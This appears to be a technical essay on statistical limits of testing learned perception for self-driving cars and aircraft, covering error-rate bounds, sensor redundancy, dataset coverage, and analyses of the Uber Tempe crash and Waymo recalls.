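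A simplified lane-keeping system shows how the range follows from the controller. Suppose that a car 1.8 metres wide drives in a lane 3.5 metres wide. The centre of the car may then be at most 0.85 metres from the centre of the lane. Let d be its true offset and d + e the offset that the camera software reports. At each step, the controller removes half of the reported offset, while wind and bumps move the car by up to 0.1 metres. The new offset is

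d − (d + e)/2 + w = (d − e)/2 + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

This stays within 0.85 metres as long as d − e is between −1.5 and 1.5 metres. In the middle of the lane, the software can therefore be wrong by up to 1.5 metres in either direction. At the right-hand edge, where d is 0.85, it can report an offset up to 2.35 metres too large, but at most 0.65 metres too small. Overestimating the offset only makes the car steer back harder, while underestimating it can let the car leave the lane. A test set that treats all one-metre errors the same would not capture this difference.

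*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* reports that researchers have constructed contracts of this kind from data for vision-based lane keeping and automated landing. They could then prove, for instance, that a car stays in its lane. But the proof depends on the perception system satisfying the contract, and the researchers could check this only on recorded inputs and outputs, because the path from the scene to the network's output is too complicated to analyse.

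*VISION-SLS* (2026) has a similar condition. It plans a vehicle's route and steering corrections together, using a learned bound on the perception error, and guarantees safety only if the true error never exceeds that bound. No finite set of measurements can prove that the bound will hold for future images. In an experiment with a small autonomous car, the method kept the car safe in every run, compared with 93% of runs for an earlier method.

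*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) also starts from the needs of the whole system, but derives an error rate instead of a range. Its system confirms a sign only after several detections, so the detector is allowed to miss the sign in up to 10% of individual images. For example, if a sign appears in ten images, five detections are enough to confirm it, and the misses are independent, the system overlooks the sign about once in 6,800 times. But glare that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next, so the system could overlook the sign much more often.

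Contracts work best for quantities that engineers can measure without an annotator, such as a car's position in its lane. Engineers then need examples only to check the network, not to define the right answer. A contract for pedestrians could limit the error in a pedestrian's reported position relative to the car's path, and how late the report may come. But engineers would still need labelled images to define the difference between a pedestrian and a mannequin.

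## What a passed test says about the error rate

A carmaker can run its detector on labelled images and count the errors. Suppose for now that every label is correct and that the test images are independent draws from the conditions of use. The count then estimates the network's risk. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* equates this risk with the "probability of failure on demand" in the safety standard IEC 61508, so in principle a test on images can estimate a number that safety engineers already use.

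### No errors in n images

If the true error rate is p, the probability of getting n independent images right is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a perfect score rules out every p that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound is

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Other confidence levels replace the 3 with another number.

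| Error rate to rule out | Images at 50% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | 30 million | 46 million |

A test of 1,000 images is too small to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) prove in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a system with error rate p passes a test of 1/p samples with a probability of at least e⁻², or 13.5%. For small p the actual probability is about 37%, so a system with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass the 1,000-image test more than a third of the time.

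The 95% describes the test, not the system that passed it. Suppose 100 systems take the test with 3,000 images. Ninety are faulty and err on average once in 1,000 images, while the other ten never err. About 4.5 of the faulty systems and all ten of the others will pass, so about 31% of the systems with a perfect score are faulty. Deciding how far to trust a particular system therefore also requires some estimate, made without the test result, of how good it was likely to be.

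### Some errors in n images

Most detectors make mistakes on a test set. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound for this case. If p̂ is the observed error rate on n independent images, the probability that the true rate is higher by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ p̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

A detector that makes 50 errors on 10,000 images has an observed error rate of 0.5%. With δ = 0.05, the square root is √(3.0/20,000), or 1.2%, so we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most 1.7%.

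Hoeffding's inequality holds for any average of independent scores between 0 and 1, including the average overlap between predicted and labelled boxes. Because it is so general, its bound is loose when errors are rare. An exact calculation for the same 50 errors gives an upper bound of about 0.63%. If a test finds no errors, showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 1.5 million images with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three.

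### Frames, hours and averages

Video frames break the assumption of independence because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. A detector that misses someone in a grey coat against a grey wall will probably keep missing them until the person or the camera moves. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces a million frames in just over nine hours. If a situation lasts ten seconds on average, those frames contain only about 3,300 situations. A perfect score then shows that the detector errs in fewer than about 1 in 1,100 situations. Treating the frames as independent would give a bound of 1 in 330,000 frames.

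Statisticians can correct for such clusters by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per situation and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same situation. With m = 300 and ρ = 0.3, a million frames carry about as much information as 11,000 independent ones. But ρ can't be estimated from a test without errors, so it is safer to count situations. Even these may be too similar if they all come from one drive on a wet afternoon. Reliability researchers are still studying the problem, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work on demonstrating reliability with possibly correlated tests.

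Safety requirements usually limit failures per hour, and a rate per image can look much better than the hourly rate it implies. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the conversion. If a system processes K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, independently, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

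1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

At 30 frames a second, K is 108,000 frames an hour. An error rate of 1 in 10 million frames therefore means an error about every 93 hours on average, and even a perfect score on 30 million independent images does not rule out that rate.

If the errors come in runs of 30, the same error rate per image means one run every 2,800 hours. Runs are less frequent than single errors, but during each one the car misses something for a whole second, in which it travels 30 metres at motorway speed. It travels only one metre during a single bad frame.

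An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the same lane, the car must start braking at once, at 3 metres per second squared or more. If it is at the roadside, the car can carry on. A position error of five metres can make one case look like the other, although it is only 3.3% of the distance and would hardly affect an average.

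Testing a separate error limit for each dangerous condition takes many more images. If a detector makes no errors on 30,000 independent images, we can be 95% confident that its overall error rate is below 1 in 10,000. If only 300 of those images show children at night, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate for children at night is below 1 in 100.

### One test set, many networks

The rule of three applies to one system, chosen before anyone looks at the test results. Suppose a team tests 20 networks on the same 3,000 images. If each network makes one error per 1,000 images on average, and their errors are independent, each has a 5% chance of a perfect score. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the team could then report only that network and its perfect score.

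The correction requires relatively few extra images if the team chooses all the networks in advance, because learning theory's formula for candidate functions then applies. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 6,000 images for 20 networks and about 9,900 for 1,000 networks.

Developers seldom work this way. They test a network, learn whether it passed, change it and test again, so the test results influence which networks they build. Each test has two possible results, so 100 tests can lead to as many as 2¹⁰⁰ different networks. With that number, the formula gives about 72,000 images. If developers also see which images failed, they can train the network on those images, and a later perfect score on them is almost no evidence of a low error rate.

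*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the software company Daedalean, warns that testing several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantees unless developers control it carefully. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) proposes that a separate team keep a "certification set" that the developers never see. The developers then can't train on the failures, but they still learn something each time a network is rejected.

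Retraining a network to correct a failure also makes it a new system, because retraining can change its answer to any image, just as a new random seed did for the ImageNet networks. A team that retrains therefore can't simply add the old network's successes to the new one's. By contrast, a repair to ordinary software may introduce a fault, but it leaves most of the program unchanged.

### The limit on testing alone

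Commercial aircraft are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would expect to wait 114 years. Finding and repairing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure rates from an experiment in which programmers removed faults one at a time. For one program, they predicted that programmers would have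 to remove 23 faults to reach a low enough failure rate, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

The limit is less severe for systems that handle fewer inputs. By their calculation, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it could pass the same test in 16 days. Software that reads medical scans is closer to this case, because a hospital may care about an error rate of one in 1,000 patients, which takes about 3,000 patients to test.

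Butler and Finelli also point out that testers have to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. For images, this means labelling, and 30 million labels at ten seconds each would take 83,000 hours, or about 50 years of one person's working time. If 1% of the labels were wrong, even a perfect detector would appear to make 300,000 errors.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does a similar calculation for whole cars, using American accident rates from 2013. The years in brackets assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

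| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

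The first row uses the rule of three at 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement. A fleet of 5,000 cars on the same schedule would cover 275 million miles in three months, but it would still need about ten years to cover 11 billion, and the public would share the road with an unproven system throughout. The table shows that testing can establish crash rates fairly quickly. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" applies to deaths and, unless the cars are much safer than people, to injuries.

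### Adding earlier evidence

The rule of three ignores everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian statistics lets them include it by starting from a prior, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs, and updating it with the results. In a simple case of Littlewood and Strigini's model, the earlier evidence is worth b hours of failure-free operation. After a further t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

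(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t).

With no earlier evidence, b is zero. A system that has run for 1,000 hours then has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and showing an even chance of lasting 10⁹ hours requires a test of 10⁹ hours. If b is a million, a test of 1,000 hours raises the time the system has an even chance of surviving from 1,000,000 to 1,001,000 hours, so nearly all of the confidence comes from before the test.

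Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only a few beliefs, and the calculation assumes the worst prior that fits them. Suppose that the limit is one death in 100 million miles, and that engineers are 90% sure the true rate is at most a tenth of this. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly a tenth of the limit and a 10% chance that it is just above the limit. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car meets the limit are

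9 × e^(0.9n / 10⁸) to 1.

The engineers reach odds of 19 to 1, or 95%, after 83 million miles, compared with 300 million under the rule of three. If they are only 50% sure at the start, they need 327 million miles, so their prior belief doesn't reduce the mileage they need.

The method is sound, but engineers need a good reason to be 90% sure. Zhao and colleagues find a large advantage only where the design justifies strong expectations before road testing. For ordinary software, such expectations can come from checking the program against its specification. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee* considers ultra-high reliability possible for such software but unlikely for learned models, partly because they have no specification. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) observes that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance,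 which makes operational testing more important.

A developer's good record is only weak evidence that its next system will be reliable enough. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n attempts and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, the ninth system still has a 10% chance of falling short.

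### Two sensors in fog

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye propose using redundancy to reduce the data needed for testing. They want a self-driving car to cause a death at most once in 10⁹ hours of driving, about a thousand times less often than human drivers. Testing this directly would take at least 10⁹ hours, or about 30 billion miles. They say about 10⁵ hours of recorded data are enough if at least two independent sensing subsystems can detect every object.

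The saving comes from multiplying probabilities. By the rule of three, 10⁵ hours without a dangerous miss put each subsystem's rate below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the two are independent, both fail in the same hour with a probability below

(3 × 10⁻⁵)² = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which is just under the target.

This result holds only if the two subsystems fail independently, which the same data can't establish. If they failed together once in a million hours, the system's failure rate would be 1,000 times the target, yet 100,000 hours of data would have a 90% chance of containing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli made this argument about programs written by separate teams. Without independence, testers must measure the rate of joint failures directly, which requires the original amount of testing.

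Experience with software gives little reason to assume independence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs developed by teams with no contact can fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

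Fog is such an input for a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its droplets scatter both the light that reaches the camera and the lidar's pulses. Suppose that 1% of encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, and that each sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000 in clear air and 1 in 100 in fog. Suppose also that, within each kind of weather, one sensor's misses are independent of the other's.

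| | Clear air | Fog | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| One sensor misses | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,100 |
| Both miss | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |

Multiplying the two overall rates gives a predicted rate of one joint miss per 83 million encounters. The true rate is about 80 times higher, and nearly all joint misses happen in fog. Even in fog, the misses probably aren't independent, since dense patches affect both sensors.

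The second sensor is still well worth having, because in this example it makes a complete miss about 100 times rarer. But a carmaker can't claim the product of the two sensors' miss rates without checking for joint misses in conditions that affect both. Showing that both sensors miss the same pedestrian less than once in 10,000 encounters in fog would take about 30,000 separate encounters, which is difficult but much more practical than 10⁹ hours.

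Radar complements a camera better because it works in fog. The two can still share weaknesses unrelated to weather. For example, both may have learned from the same faulty labels to ignore wheelchair users.

### Errors that last one frame

A car doesn't need a correct answer for every frame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a system that misses a slower vehicle 100 metres ahead once, then detects it 100 milliseconds later. Passengers would not notice the delay. They make this point about comfort, but it often holds for safety too, since a car at 30 metres per second travels only three metres in that time. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) argues that sensing failures matter only if they stop the car from complying with a verifiable safety model, such as rules for keeping a safe distance.

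This is a good reason to test for sustained misses instead of single wrong frames. A tester could count a failure only if the car fails to detect a pedestrian until it is too late to stop. Such failures should be much rarer than wrong frames. But each encounter with a pedestrian counts as one trial, however many frames it lasts, so the number of trials falls as well. Calculating the failure rate from single-frame errors would avoid this, but only by treating successive frames as independent again.

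Engineers can also design the rest of the system so that it tolerates more failures by the network. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear power never credited safety-critical software with fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked for the autonomous-aircraft company Xwing, apply the same approach to a landing aid. Their illustrative analysis allows a wrong pitch angle only once in 10⁹ approaches, but allows the network to fail to detect the runway once in 10,000, because conventional subsystems monitor and limit its output. By the rule of three, 30,000 independent approaches without a detection failure would demonstrate the latter rate.

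The requirement is realistic only if the other subsystems cope when the network fails. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee* says the network's overall error rate is enough to calculate the risk if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. If they are related, engineers need a bound on the error for the particular input, because an average would hide the cases where the network and other components fail together.

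The paper proposes obtaining such bounds with a monitor that runs alongside the network. Engineers record how the network represents known images internally, group similar representations into "boxes", and label each box good or bad according to whether the network's answers there were right. In use, the monitor accepts the network's answer if the new image falls into a good box and rejects it if the image falls into a bad one. Hoeffding's inequality or a similar method bounds the error in each box, and a second calculation bounds the probability of misjudging whether a future image falls into a known box. The paper leaves combining the two bounds to future work.

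The monitor lets the car slow down when it meets an unfamiliar image, without waiting for the network to fail. The rule of three still applies, however. If there are 1,000 good boxes and each needs an error rate below 1 in 1,000, engineers need about 3 million independent, correctly labelled images, even if the network gets all of them right. A stricter monitor can make the accepted answers safer by rejecting more images, but if it rejects every image, the car has no perception system.

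## Whether the test set covers the conditions of use

Every bound on an error rate so far has assumed that the test images are a random sample of the images the system will receive in use. Developers rarely have such a sample. They record images where their test cars drive, then sell the system in places with different weather, road signs and ways of crossing the street. This difference between the inputs in testing and in use is called distribution shift.

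### Representativeness and coverage

A test set is representative if each condition is as common in the test images as in the images the system receives in use. It has coverage, or completeness, if it includes every relevant condition, preferably with enough images of each to measure the error rate under that condition.

A dataset can have one property without the other. In the example below, a detector works well by day but badly in fog. There are two test sets, each containing 1,000 images.

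| Condition | Share of use | True error rate | Images in set A | Images in set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 250 |
| Clear night | 25% | 1% | 250 | 250 |
| Rain | 4.95% | 2% | 50 | 250 |
| Fog | 0.05% | 40% | 0 | 250 |
| **Overall error rate** | | **0.44%** | **0.42% expected** | **10.8% expected** |

Set A is as representative as 1,000 images can be, and it gives nearly the right overall error rate. But it contains no images of fog, so testing on it would not reveal that the detector misses 40% of pedestrians in fog. Set B reveals this, but it gives an overall error rate about 25 times too high.

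If engineers know how often each condition occurs, they can correct the result from set B by weighting:

error rate in use = Σₐ P(a) × (error rate in condition a),

where P(a) is the share of condition a in use. The correction is rough here, because 250 daytime images will usually contain no error at all.

Some developers choose unrepresentative test images on purpose. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) borrow from software testing the idea that a good test is likely to expose a fault. They add images to fill gaps in the test set and treat a drop in measured performance as a sign that the new images are useful. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the resulting score no longer estimates the error rate in use.

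Completeness and representativeness are harder to measure than to define. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a two-year project on measuring them, which Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) summarise in *MLEAP Final Report*. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect the two properties, and tested methods on data that included aircraft inspection photographs and collision-avoidance tables. None of the methods could isolate any of these factors, and all of them needed experts to interpret the results.

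### The operational design domain

Which conditions are relevant depends on where and when the system is meant to work. Engineers state this in the operational design domain (ODD). The standard SAE J3016 defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system is designed, including limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. An ODD might be "motorways in Arizona, day and night, without standing water".

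A narrow operational design domain (ODD) reduces the amount of data a developer needs. A carmaker that excludes snow doesn't need to show that its detector finds pedestrians in snow. But the car has to detect when it starts snowing, so the carmaker still needs some images of snow to test whether it does.

Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes five steps for turning an ODD into data requirements:

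1. Describe the intended conditions in ordinary language.
2. Break the description down into dimensions, such as road type, weather and the presence of other vehicles.
3. Write a formal list of scenarios. Each combines the vehicle's own motion, the possible motions of other road users, and an environment, such as a city street with at least 500 lux of light.
4. Check which of these dimensions and scenarios an existing dataset contains.
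5. Remove the data that the ODD doesn't require, and collect more where scenarios are missing or too rare.

Rabe then asks whether every scenario has data, whether there is enough of it, and whether the data represent the operational design domain without bias. These questions make it possible to check the requirements, although Rabe lists trials on KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes as future work.

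Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, give examples of incomplete datasets, such as one with no night images for a car that will drive at night. They also warn against drawing training and test images from the same streets. They cite a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two datasets used to train networks that draw road maps. In both datasets, the same places appear in the training and test sets, and the networks performed significantly worse when the researchers tested them on places that were not in the training set. Whether the overlap matters depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car is designed to drive. It is less of a problem for a robotaxi that will always drive the same streets than for a car that customers can take anywhere.

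### Combinations of conditions

Suppose that an ODD distinguishes 5 types of weather, 4 light levels, 6 road types, 5 types of object and 4 degrees of occlusion. The number of combinations is

5 × 4 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 2,400.

A test set with one image of each is manageable. But even if there were no errors, bounding every error rate at 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 images of each, or 7.2 million in total.

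Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values, such as rain with a roundabout, or a cyclist with darkness. This takes far fewer tests, because each situation covers ten pairs at once. Thirty situations are enough here. Number the values of each attribute from 0, and combine each of the first five road types r with each weather type w. Then choose the other values by

object = r + w, light = r + 2w, occlusion = r + 3w,

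subtracting 5 until the result is between 0 and 4. Light and occlusion have no value 4, so any value will do in its place. For any two attributes, each pair of values then appears at least once in these 25 situations. The sixth road type needs five more, one for each type of weather, with the other attributes numbered like the weather. Fewer than 30 situations can't work, because road type and weather alone form 30 pairs.

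Sahu and Carlan use k-projection coverage, which extends this idea to combinations of k attributes. In this example, covering every combination of three attributes takes at least 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 situations, and covering every combination of all five takes the full 2,400. The 30 situations that cover every pair can expose a detector that always misses cyclists in the dark, but they may not expose one that misses cyclists only when it is dark, it is raining and a parked car hides their legs.

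Some combinations of conditions don't occur. Sahu and Carlan's measure could suggest an image with sunshine, snow and a rainbow, so they check whether its suggestions are plausible. Rabe excludes a car crossing a two-lane motorway. Such exclusions save effort, but they rely on engineers' beliefs about what can happen, which can be wrong. For example, drivers occasionally turn around on motorways.

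The main weakness of any coverage figure is that it measures only the conditions people listed. A dataset can cover all 2,400 combinations and contain nobody pushing a bicycle, because that isn't on the list. Adding an attribute with three values would triple the number to 7,200, but somebody has to think of the attribute first. The definition of "pedestrian" had the same problem, since nobody could tell when the list of alternatives was complete. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that many inputs will remain untested and recommend monitors that restrict the network's output when an untested input occurs.

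### The long tail

Recording everything that happens on the road avoids the need for a list, but it is slow. Most driving consists of a few common situations, and the rest is a "long tail" of many situations that are each rare. If there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average, then it meets something unusual every 10,000 miles on average.

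| Miles driven | Kinds met at least once | Average distance to the next new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 632 | 27,000 miles |
| 20 million | 865 | 74,000 miles |
| 30 million | 950 | 200,000 miles |

The fleet would have to drive about 75 million miles on average to meet all 1,000 kinds, because as it records more kinds, more of its encounters are repeats. In reality, some kinds are much rarer than others, which makes the last ones even harder to find.

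Statisticians can estimate how much is still missing without knowing what it is. By a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing, the probability that the next unusual situation will be of a new kind is roughly

(number of kinds met exactly once) / (number of unusual situations met).

After 10 million miles in the example, the fleet has met about 1,000 unusual situations, and about 368 kinds have occurred exactly once, so the formula gives an estimate of 37%, which is correct. To use the formula on real recordings, people must decide when two situations are of the same kind, but the result could still show a carmaker that its data is far from complete.

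Developers can speed up the search by selecting which recordings to label. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which software flags likely mistakes in a fleet's recordings, annotators relabel them, and developers retrain the network. They report that Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, and that Waymo uses a separate model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles. Annotators could never review that much material. But the software can only flag recordings that contain some sign of a problem. If a detector confidently overlooks a person at the roadside and nothing happens, the software may not flag the recording.

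### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

Even a new test set made in nearly the same way as the old one can give different results. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on this set, known as ImageNetV2, was typically 11 to 14 percentage points lower. AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and PNASNet, the best they tested, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

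The ranking of the networks hardly changed on the new images, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. This counts against one possible explanation, that years of testing on the same images had favoured networks that happened to suit them. If that were the case, later improvements should have partly disappeared on the new images.

Recht and colleagues found that the selection of images mattered much more. Mechanical Turk workers checked the candidate images, as they had for the original ImageNet, and the main version of ImageNetV2 was built to match how often workers had accepted the original images. In a version that required at least 70% of workers to accept an image, average accuracy fell by only about 3 points. In a version made of the most widely accepted images, it rose by about 2 points. This selection condition changed the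 scores by 14 points, though an ODD would be unlikely to list it.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a flaw in the matching. Because only a few workers judged each image, some poor images received high acceptance rates by luck, so the new images were harder than the matching suggested. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

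*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, found that trained people were equally accurate on the original ImageNet test set and the newer ImageNetV2, while every network was less accurate on ImageNetV2. More varied training data can reduce this drop, even if nobody has listed the conditions the data should include. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported that CLIP, which learned from captioned images, and ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet, both score 76.2% on the original test set, but CLIP scores 70.1% on ImageNetV2 and ResNet-101 scores 64.3%. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) traced CLIP's advantage mainly to the diversity of its training images.

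A system's score can stay stable when conditions change even if the system doesn't cope with the change. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) tested 12 vision-language models on questions about road scenes, with clean images, degraded images and no images at all. The models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or hints in the question, even without an image. If models can do well on a test set by guessing, their scores can't establish whether they still detect the road in fog.

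### A woman pushing a bicycle

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

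| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
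| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was crossing. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that objects classed as "other" would stay still. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms, and it was designed not to brake hard if it could no longer avoid the collision.

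The car could still have stopped if the software had predicted her path 2.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 50 metres away, travelling at 44.6 miles per hour. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, built up over 1.4 seconds, and the car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits.

More driving on the same route would probably not have helped, since Uber's fleet had already driven it about 50,000 times. Labelled images of people pushing bicycles, or a separate class for them, might have made the classification steadier, but the next person could be pushing a pram or a shopping trolley. Requiring the software to keep track of an object's movement whatever class it assigns would have helped in all these cases. Uber made this change after the crash.

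The NTSB named the operator's inattention, not the software, as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. The NTSB listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

### A pole in an alley

In May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. Waymo recalled the software of all 672 affected cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the company lists four conditions that had to coincide:

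- the pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface;
- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score";
- the pole was in the car's intended path;
- no other object nearby would have made the car steer clear.

The car's software had evidently registered the pole, since it assigned it a low damage score. In *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman suspects that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the combination of pulling over and a nearby pole led to the crash. He also asks how the low score for utility poles got through reviews, simulation and road tests.

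Testing pairs of conditions could easily have missed this fault. Besides the damage score, the filing lists three yes-or-no conditions, and four tests can cover every pair of their values without including the case where all three are true. More images of poles might have corrected the damage score, and tests of pulling over in alleys would probably have exposed the fault. A new "pole" class would not have helped if its damage score stayed low. The simplest protection would have been a requirement never to drive into a permanent object, whatever its score. Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles and added the missing road edges to its maps.

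### Closed lanes, hand signals and floods

Waymo's problems with roadworks in 2026 show that a fix based on known failures may not cover the next ones. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into roadworks, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed motorway lanes. The software had failed to recognise the roadworks, given priority to avoiding other hazards, or done both. By the end of June, Waymo had updated all 3,871 affected cars to recognise roadworks better and give them higher priority.

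*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that one car had tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo's cars from its motorways, and Waymo suspended motorway trips nationwide while it worked on a remedy.

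More examples of cones and signs would probably help with ordinary roadworks, and road authorities can supply the locations of planned closures. But a rolling roadblock may have no cones and isn't on any map. "Closed lane" is a human category like "pedestrian", and the police can close a lane in ways that no dataset contains. Requiring cars to slow down and ask for remote help whenever a lane might be closed would cover more cases, but would cause some unnecessary stops. Rivers also cites Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but cars with a low average crash rate can still fail repeatedly in one condition.

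On the day it recalled the cars over closed lanes, Waymo issued another recall over police officers directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) describes the collision behind it, in which a car followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. "No hand signal" is the correct label for an image without a visible officer, so more images with that label would not teach the car to wait. The missing requirement is that an officer's instruction to stop remains in force until the officer or someone else lifts it.

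A recall earlier that year concerned how Waymo's cars responded to flood water they had detected. On 20 April, an empty car detected potentially impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Better labels or a new class for water would have changed little, because the car lacked a rule to stop. As an interim measure, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

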